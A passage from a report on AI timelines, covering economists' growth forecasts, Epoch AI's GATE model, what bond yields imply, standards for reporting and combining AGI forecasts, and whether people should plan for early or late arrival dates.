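The economists estimate that the US economy in 2050 would be 25% larger than they otherwise expect. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labour force participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and most of the rest to an ageing population. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

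Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption to explain why such capable AI would add so little growth. They also pointed to trade wars, ageing, falling immigration and shortages of chips and energy, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. Some thought enough people might leave work to reduce output.

But delay can't be the whole explanation. If AI surpassed people at most tasks in 2030 and the economy needed 15 years to catch up, growth should be much faster in the late 2040s than in the late 2020s. The median economist expects it to rise only from 3.3% to 3.5%. Lower labor force participation offsets part of the acceleration, because growth in output per hour of work rises from 3.2% to 4.0% a year, about twice its 2025 rate. Still, these economists seem to think AI's effect will be moderate as well as late.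 They also expect people to use generative AI in 62% of working hours by 2050 in this scenario, so they are assuming wide adoption.

### Are the economists too cautious?

A 25% gain looks modest under the bottleneck formula. If displaced workers can move to other tasks, output rises by 25% when only 11–15% of tasks become practically free, for an elasticity of substitution between 0.3 and 0.5. If nobody changes jobs, about 41% of tasks must become practically free at an elasticity of 0.3. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at *most* tasks, and firms have two decades to make use of it. The economists could still be right if AI remains expensive to run or the law keeps people in many jobs, but such obstacles would have to be strong and last a long time.

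Karger and colleagues raise several doubts about their results. The survey website displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn participants' forecasts towards those rates. The rapid scenario may be too mild to capture what the most bullish people in the industry expect. Participants who departed from the scenario's wording usually imagined AI that was better at thinking, and robots that were less capable, than the scenario described. An economy without capable robots would grow more slowly.

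The sample is another weakness. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger, less often cited and more often European than the full group invited, though adjusting for experience and region made little difference. The survey also closed eight months before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. More recent news might change the 14%, but perhaps not the growth figures. In February 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's participants had, but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

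This fits the survey's most surprising result. Tom Cunningham, who compiled published growth forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), had concluded that forecasters disagree about AI and not about economics. Karger and colleagues found the opposite. They divided the total variation in economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030 into its sources:

- 79% came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario.
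- 16% came from economists disagreeing about growth within the same scenario.
- 5% came from individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario would occur.
- 0.3% came from economists disagreeing about which scenario would occur.

So if these economists all agreed on what AI will be able to do in 2030, most of their disagreement about growth would remain, because almost nobody in the group expects dramatic growth even in the rapid scenario. The result could differ in another group. If someone expected the rapid scenario to bring growth of 20% a year, their overall growth forecast would depend heavily on whether they gave that scenario a 5% or a 50% chance. In the extreme path that Korinek and colleagues model, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work, which is less work than AI could do in the survey's rapid scenario.

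### GATE: an economy that adopts AI at once

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation of the world economy in which most of the causes of delay are missing. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It runs in a loop:

1. The economy invests in chips and in research on better chips and algorithms, which increases effective compute.
2. Some of this compute trains more capable AI, which can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy.
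3. The rest runs AI workers, who produce output together with people, equipment and natural resources.
4. Part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest at each point to maximize the value people get from their consumption over time. The cost of new computing capacity rises steeply with the speed of construction.

With GATE's default settings, growth passes 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can do roughly 50–70%. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, were surprised that growth rose so early (*AI and explosive growth redux*, 2025). The bottleneck formula helps explain why it does. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, at which making 30% of tasks free multiplies output by 2.4. Spread over five years, that is growth of almost 20% a year. GATE's economy automates this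 quickly because it invests so much.

Potlogea and Ho then assumed, more pessimistically, that AI developers captured only part of the value of their research, that investors were unsure whether AI would ever be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and that displaced workers never found other work. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive at around full automation.

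If GATE is roughly right, AGI is not necessary for transformative growth. But its default settings also produce growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The hosts of a podcast on economics and technology were incredulous at that figure in Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. The model's optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The reasoning is that the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, so automating their work sooner would justify enormous spending. Adding the first two pessimistic changes lowers the figure only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why real investors spend so much less.

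The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists what the model leaves out. The model has no regulations that reserve jobs for people, no shortages of training data and no competition between AI companies, and it assumes AI can do physical work without robots. These simplifications make its growth too fast, but it also assumes that technology outside AI never improves, which has the opposite effect. Epoch AI advises against treating the results as precise predictions and has since written that the model still needs calibrating against real data. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, praised its detailed treatment of chips and software.

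GATE's most serious gap for estimating the interval is that it leaves out the time firms need to reorganise. It allows time to build computing capacity, but assumes that firms hand a task to AI as soon as AI can do it and there is enough compute to run it. It therefore shows how fast an economy could grow if firms were always ready for the next AI model. The survey's economists assumed nearly the opposite, and the true growth rate is probably somewhere in the wide range between 3.5% and 20%.

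### What interest rates reveal

If investors believed in anything like GATE's results, interest rates should be higher. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish make this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save today, since an extra dollar will mean less to them then, and many would rather borrow. To attract savers, borrowers have to offer a higher *real* interest rate, the rate minus expected inflation. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so either expectation should push real rates up.

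A standard approximation is

*real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of catastrophe*

where *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they become richer. With impatience at 1% and *γ* at 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, while expected growth of 20% gives 21%.

Investors who are unsure would demand a yield in between. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years might be worthless to its owner by then, because AI has either made everyone extremely rich or killed them. If the chance of this is *p*, buyers will pay only 1 − *p* of the normal price. Spread over 30 years, that discount raises the yearly yield by about (1 − *p*)^(−1/30) − 1.

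| Chance of such a transformation within 30 years | Extra yield, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 75% | 4.7 |
| 90% | 8.0 |

Because real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low in 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong.

Rates have risen since then. Yields on 30-year US government bonds were about 5% in July (Ma 2026, *US 30-year Treasury streak*) and reached their highest level since 2007 in August (Richmond 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield Hits Highest Level Since 2007*). Real rates across the major economies were the highest in more than a decade (Robertson 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*).

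These are still ordinary rates. If investors expect inflation of 2.5%, a 5% yield is a real rate of 2.5%. The approximation above gives the same real rate with growth of 1.5% a year and no catastrophe. Even if one percentage point of the real rate came from expectations about AI, the table would imply only about a one-in-four chance of a complete transformation within 30 years.

It is also doubtful that such expectations caused the rise. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* attributes it to technology companies, which are borrowing heavily to build data centres and so competing with other borrowers. This borrowing could raise yields even if savers did not expect to become much richer. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), Robin Brooks, who writes about bond markets, instead blames government deficits. He argues that the US budget deficit stands out in the data on saving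 and investment. Corporate borrowing is well below its level in the technology bubble of the early 2000s.

Brooks tested this using a fall in AI shares in early November, when investors had become worried about permits and regulations for data centres. If AI had been holding long-term yields up, they should have dropped too. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) shows that they hardly moved. One week is weak evidence, but it counts against both AI explanations, because expectations of rapid growth and of borrowing should both have weakened.

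In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) ran a larger test, measuring how US government bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect faster growth, yields should have risen, but on average they fell by more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. The models may have disappointed investors who had expected more, or the releases may have made a catastrophe seem less likely. Yields alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because expecting either extreme wealth or extinction would raise them. With so few releases, unrelated economic news could also explain some of the fall, and the data end before the recent acceleration in AI.

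Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes the theory behind the test, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only made today's goods more plentiful, an extra dollar would indeed matter less in the future. But if it led to new goods that people badly wanted, such as a treatment that added 30 years to their lives, they might save more to afford them, and rates could fall.

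Investors could also be wrong. Most forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities, and bond traders have no obvious advantage over them. Someone who disagrees with the market can't easily correct it, because a bet on higher rates might lose money for years before it paid off, and would pay nothing if AI killed everyone.

Bond prices depend on when people expect to become richer, which could be long after they expect AI to become capable. An investor who was certain that AGI would arrive in 2030, but thought the economy would take until 2060 to change, would have no reason to demand a high rate on a 30-year bond. Interest rates at ordinary levels are therefore evidence that investors don't expect an early economic transformation, but much weaker evidence that they don't expect early AGI.

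## How should a timeline forecast be reported and used?

A bond yield mixes investors' beliefs about several events, dates and probabilities, and nobody can separate them again. A forecaster who publishes a timeline can keep them apart from the start. Epidemiologists already have standard guidelines for reporting forecasts of outbreaks, as Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, a tutorial on combining forecasts. A similar standard for AI timelines would have seven parts:

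1. *The event and its resolution criteria.* The forecaster should write down what would count, who will judge it and when. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the forecast was right, and two people who seem to disagree may be predicting different things.
2. *At least three percentiles.* The 10th, 50th and 90th show how uncertain the forecaster is and how lopsided the distribution is.
3. *The chance that it never happens.* Readers need to know whether the percentiles include this chance or assume that the event happens eventually.
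4. *The conditions.* The most important is usually whether the forecaster assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.
5. *The model's result, separate from the forecaster's overall judgement.* Every model leaves things out. Readers who dislike the forecaster's correction can then undo it.
6. *The input that moves the result most.* This tells readers which new evidence should change their minds.
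7. *The date, and what has changed since the last version.* A median can move because AI improved faster than expected or because the forecaster fixed a mistake, and a fixed mistake is not news about AI.

The AI Futures Project's August update does much of this. For example, Halstead published the model's probabilities alongside his own lower ones. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had already seen the result of the simple uplift calculation.

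### Rewriting "AGI by 2030"

Here is one thing that a person who says "AGI by 2030" might mean. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Event | A system on sale to the public matches experienced professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in a fixed test of 100 desk jobs, at no greater cost. Three named judges decide each January. |
| Percentiles | 10% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030, 90% by the end of 2060 |
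| Never | 5%, which the percentiles take into account |
| Conditions | Nobody deliberately slows AI down. The forecaster sees a 25% chance that somebody will, and in that case only a 15% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. |
| Model and judgement | The model gives 60% by the end of 2030. The forecaster lowered this to 50% because the model leaves out shortages of training data. |
| Most important input | The growth of AI's uplift to researchers. If it doubles every eight months instead of every five, the median moves to 2033. |
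| Date and changes | 5 December 2026. The median was 2032 in June. Faster AI research moved it one year earlier, and fixing an error in the model moved it another. |

From the row on conditions, readers can work out the overall chance of AGI by the end of 2030, which is 75% × 50% + 25% × 15%, or about 41%. So this forecaster thinks AGI probably won't arrive by then, though they would probably have said "AGI by 2030" in conversation.

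Few people want to read seven rows. For a general audience, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. That is honest and easy to follow, but "can't rule out" could mean 2% or 40%. A short version of the invented forecast might read, "If nobody slows it down, there's about an even chance by the end of 2030. It could come next year, and it could take until the 2060s or never happen." One reader told Ord that even three numbers would confuse most of their friends. Another pointed out that American colleges publish the 25th and 75th percentiles of their students' test scores, and that families seem to understand them. To help settle this, researchers could show people different versions and then ask how likely it is that AGI will *not* have arrived by 2035.

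### Combining two forecasts

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by the end of 2030 and another gives it 10%. Someone who trusts them equally should average the two probabilities, which gives 35%. If they trust the first forecaster twice as much, the weighted average is about 43%. Repeating this for other years produces a combined distribution over arrival dates.

| By the end of | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Average |
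|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 50% | 8% | 29% |
| 2030 | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| 2035 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 2040 | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 2051 | 94% | 50% | 72% |

The two forecasters' medians are 2029 and 2051, which average 2040. The median of their combined forecast is 2035, because the first forecaster puts most of the probability in a few years and the second spreads it over many. If the second forecaster's median were 2091 but the probabilities up to 2040 were unchanged, the average of the medians would rise to 2060, while the combined median would stay at 2035.

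Averaging dates is sometimes appropriate. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, compare the two methods using disease forecasts. In their example, one forecast is centred on 100 cases with a standard deviation of 10, and the other on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging the values at each percentile gives a single peak at 110, with a standard deviation of 7.5. Averaging the probabilities gives two peaks and a standard deviation of about 12.7. Averaging values suits forecasts that are noisy estimates of the same distribution, because their errors should cancel out. Averaging probabilities suits forecasts that describe different possible futures, any of which might be right.

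AI forecasters mostly disagree because they have different ideas of how AI will develop, which is a reason to average their probabilities rather than their percentiles. Percentiles also cannot always be averaged, because a forecaster who sees a 15% chance that AGI never arrives has no 90th percentile.

The main objection to averaging probabilities is that the result can be too uncertain. Shandross and colleagues report that this tends to happen with short-term forecasts of outbreaks. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, cites evidence that averaging percentiles works better when the individual forecasts have large biases. But for longer-term predictions of COVID-19, the models were more often overconfident, and the best method was to average probabilities after dropping some extreme values. AI timelines look more like the long-term case, although nobody can check this until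 AGI arrives. Equal weights are a sensible default because AGI forecasts have no track record from which to calculate better ones.

### Different events and shared inputs

Two forecasts can be averaged only if they are for the same event. If one forecast gives a 60% chance of an automated coder and another gives a 10% chance of full automation of labour, the average, 35%, is not the probability of either event. Adamczewski could pool the two questions in the researchers' survey only because he regarded them as two wordings of one question. Forecasts of different events can still limit each other. Machines that can do every job can also write software, so full automation of labour by 2030 can't be more likely than AI that can write software by then.

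The conditions attached to a forecast need the same care. If the first forecaster's 60% is conditional on nobody slowing AI down, and they see the same risk of a slowdown as in the invented forecast, their overall chance is 49%. The average with the second forecaster's 10% then falls from 35% to 29%.

Agreement between forecasts is strong evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, "independently" gave nearly the same date for an automated coder. He had guessed the inputs without calculating what they would imply, which gives some protection against wishful thinking. But all three methods use the same model and the same assumptions about the growth of computing power, and he guessed the inputs to all three.

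Statistics offers a way to estimate how much this matters. If *n* estimates each have a typical error of *s* years, and the correlation between any two errors is *r*, the typical error of their average is

*s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*)

If three estimates are each typically off by three years and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by about 1.7 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by 2.8 years, which is hardly better than a single estimate.

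Sarma and colleagues find the general move towards earlier dates more convincing because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. This is probably right, but the people behind all three watch the same AI releases and read one another's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes.

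### Scenarios instead of a best guess

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around the most likely date. Similarly, military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be very serious, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Some preparations, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems, are worthwhile whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. Other policy choices depend on when it comes. Strict safety rules in the near term make most sense if transformative AI is coming soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes there will be time to respond. Even that approach needs early work, because governments can take years to set up better unemployment insurance and retraining.

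Sarma and colleagues think a common argument for acting early is too simple. The argument is that preparing too late could be catastrophic, whereas preparing too soon only wastes some money. But premature rules can also favour large companies over small ones and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. The argument could also justify almost any amount of spending.

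For the bets on a date, they recommend choosing in advance which developments should prompt a review, and suggest two: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and the automation of more than half of AI research. But they caution against "trip wires" that would set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and crossed other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy barely changed. People argue about what a threshold means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

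Their two examples also show that good triggers are hard to choose. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every four months from 16 hours in May 2026, AI will complete two-week projects half the time by about February 2027, but METR has few tasks long enough to detect this. Only the AI companies can see how much of their research they have automated, and Anthropic removed much of the relevant evidence from METR's report. A trigger is useful only if someone outside the companies can observe it and has a duty to hold the review.

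### Forecasting what a policy would change

A minister who knows that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether any particular policy would make it less likely. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasts that compare what would happen under different policies.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a good example. He was responding to Dario Amodei's announcement that Anthropic would delay a training run, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland used the AI Futures Model to estimate the median effect of three measures:

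- A six-week delay to one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.
- A 14-day wait before the company uses each new model for AI research postpones a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four.
- A wait of 60 to 90 days postpones the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months.

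The estimates are highly uncertain, and the one for the longest wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model. The AI Futures Project also campaigns for a slowdown. Still, these comparisons are more useful to a legislator than another arrival date, because they suggest that a short wait repeated for every model does more than a longer one-time delay.

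### Should people plan for early or late dates?

Governments can prepare for several scenarios at once, but an individual has to choose what to work on. Ord argues that people should take late dates for transformative AI as seriously as early ones, because some of the most valuable projects take years to have an effect. A book, for example, takes about five years to write, publish and reach people. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so he thinks a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Founding an organisation or a field of research can be worth even more, because organisations and fields grow.

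The calculation is sound for a project that delivers all its benefits at once after five years. Slower projects lose more of their value. One that delivered its benefits only in 2038, Ord's median, would keep half. He also expects the world of 2035 to have different leaders, different leading AI companies and perhaps a strong Chinese chip industry, so plans that depend on today's circumstances might not work by then.

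Greenblatt agrees that the distribution should be wide but replies that most people should focus on short timelines. He has three main reasons:

- *Leverage.* Each person's work matters more if AI comes soon, because fewer people are working on the problem, the risk is higher and it is easier to see what needs doing.
- *Probability.* He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five.
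- *Transfer.* Work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI comes early.

A simple calculation shows how much each reason matters. Suppose that work aimed at the next five years is worthless if AI comes later, and that work aimed at later years is worthless if AI comes sooner. With Ord's 20%, early-focused work is the better choice only if it would achieve more than four times as much in its scenario as late-focused work would in the other. With Greenblatt's 50%, any advantage is enough. (The figures differ partly because Ord's is for transformative AI and Greenblatt's is for automated research.) Now suppose that early-focused work also achieves half as much as late-focused work when AI comes late. With Ord's 20%, it then needs only a twofold advantage, so someone could accept Ord's dates and still reach Greenblatt's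 conclusion.

The blog Multiplier applies the argument to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective through the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. The table compares their total impact up to that point, first by counting years until a median date of 2033, then by weighting each period by its share of the important decisions about AI. Greenblatt roughly estimates that 15% of those decisions fall before 2029, 25% between 2029 and 2032, 20% between 2033 and 2036, and 40% later. In the last row, work before 2029 has three times the leverage, work after 2036 has a third, and the weights are rescaled to total 100.

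| Method | Start work now | Take the degree first |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the median date | 7 | 7 |
| Share of important decisions | 60 | 63 |
| The same, adjusted for leverage | 87 | 61 |

The answer depends on the leverage figure, which is close to a guess. The post adapted it from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question. But the degree is the worse choice if early work has more than 1.2 times the leverage of later work, so the conclusion would hold even if the true factor were well below three. It depends more on the assumption that students do no useful work while studying. If they could do half their usual amount, the break-even factor would be 2.4.

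Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether leverage is always higher at early dates. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to go well, and the research note's two contributors judge that it would go better if AI research became fully automated in 2035 than in 2027. A fast transition in 2027 would be more likely to leave a few people in control. One contributor estimates that the future would be 29% more valuable in the 2035 scenario, and the other estimates 54%. By these estimates, focusing on the 2027 scenario is better only if a person could reduce the risk of takeover by about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much there as in the 2035 scenario.

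Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet this test. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well within a year or two, so they should focus on dates closer to 2035. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should focus on even later dates. The contributors have little confidence in their numbers and write that they might have reached a different ranking on another day.

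Greenblatt's advice therefore seems right for people who can already do useful work on the risks he has in mind, but it is weaker for students, funders and anyone building an institution. He is sympathetic to the idea that work on making the future better, rather than just avoiding disaster, has more leverage if AI comes late. Ord wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for early dates, but he thinks the people already working on AI risk may have focused too much on them.

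### Forecasts that change the future

Planning around a forecast could also change when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how fast chips were improving. The chip industry then built its plans around it, and Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. A forecast of early AGI could work the same way, by attracting money and talent or by persuading companies and governments that they are in a race, while a forecast of late AGI could make people complacent.

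A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and its publisher now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. If governments agreed, AI 2027 would have helped make its own dates wrong. There is no sign yet of such an effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower progress, partly because AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. He was reacting more to recent progress than to any forecast.

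Forecasters can't prevent this, but they can make sure people can still judge their forecasts afterwards. They should specify in advance what would count as a slowdown, such as a law that halves the computing power companies may use for AI research. They could also predict how capable AI will be after a given amount of research computing, not just by a given date. If such a law passed, the forecast for the date would lapse, but people could still check whether each unit of computing had brought as much progress as the forecaster expected.
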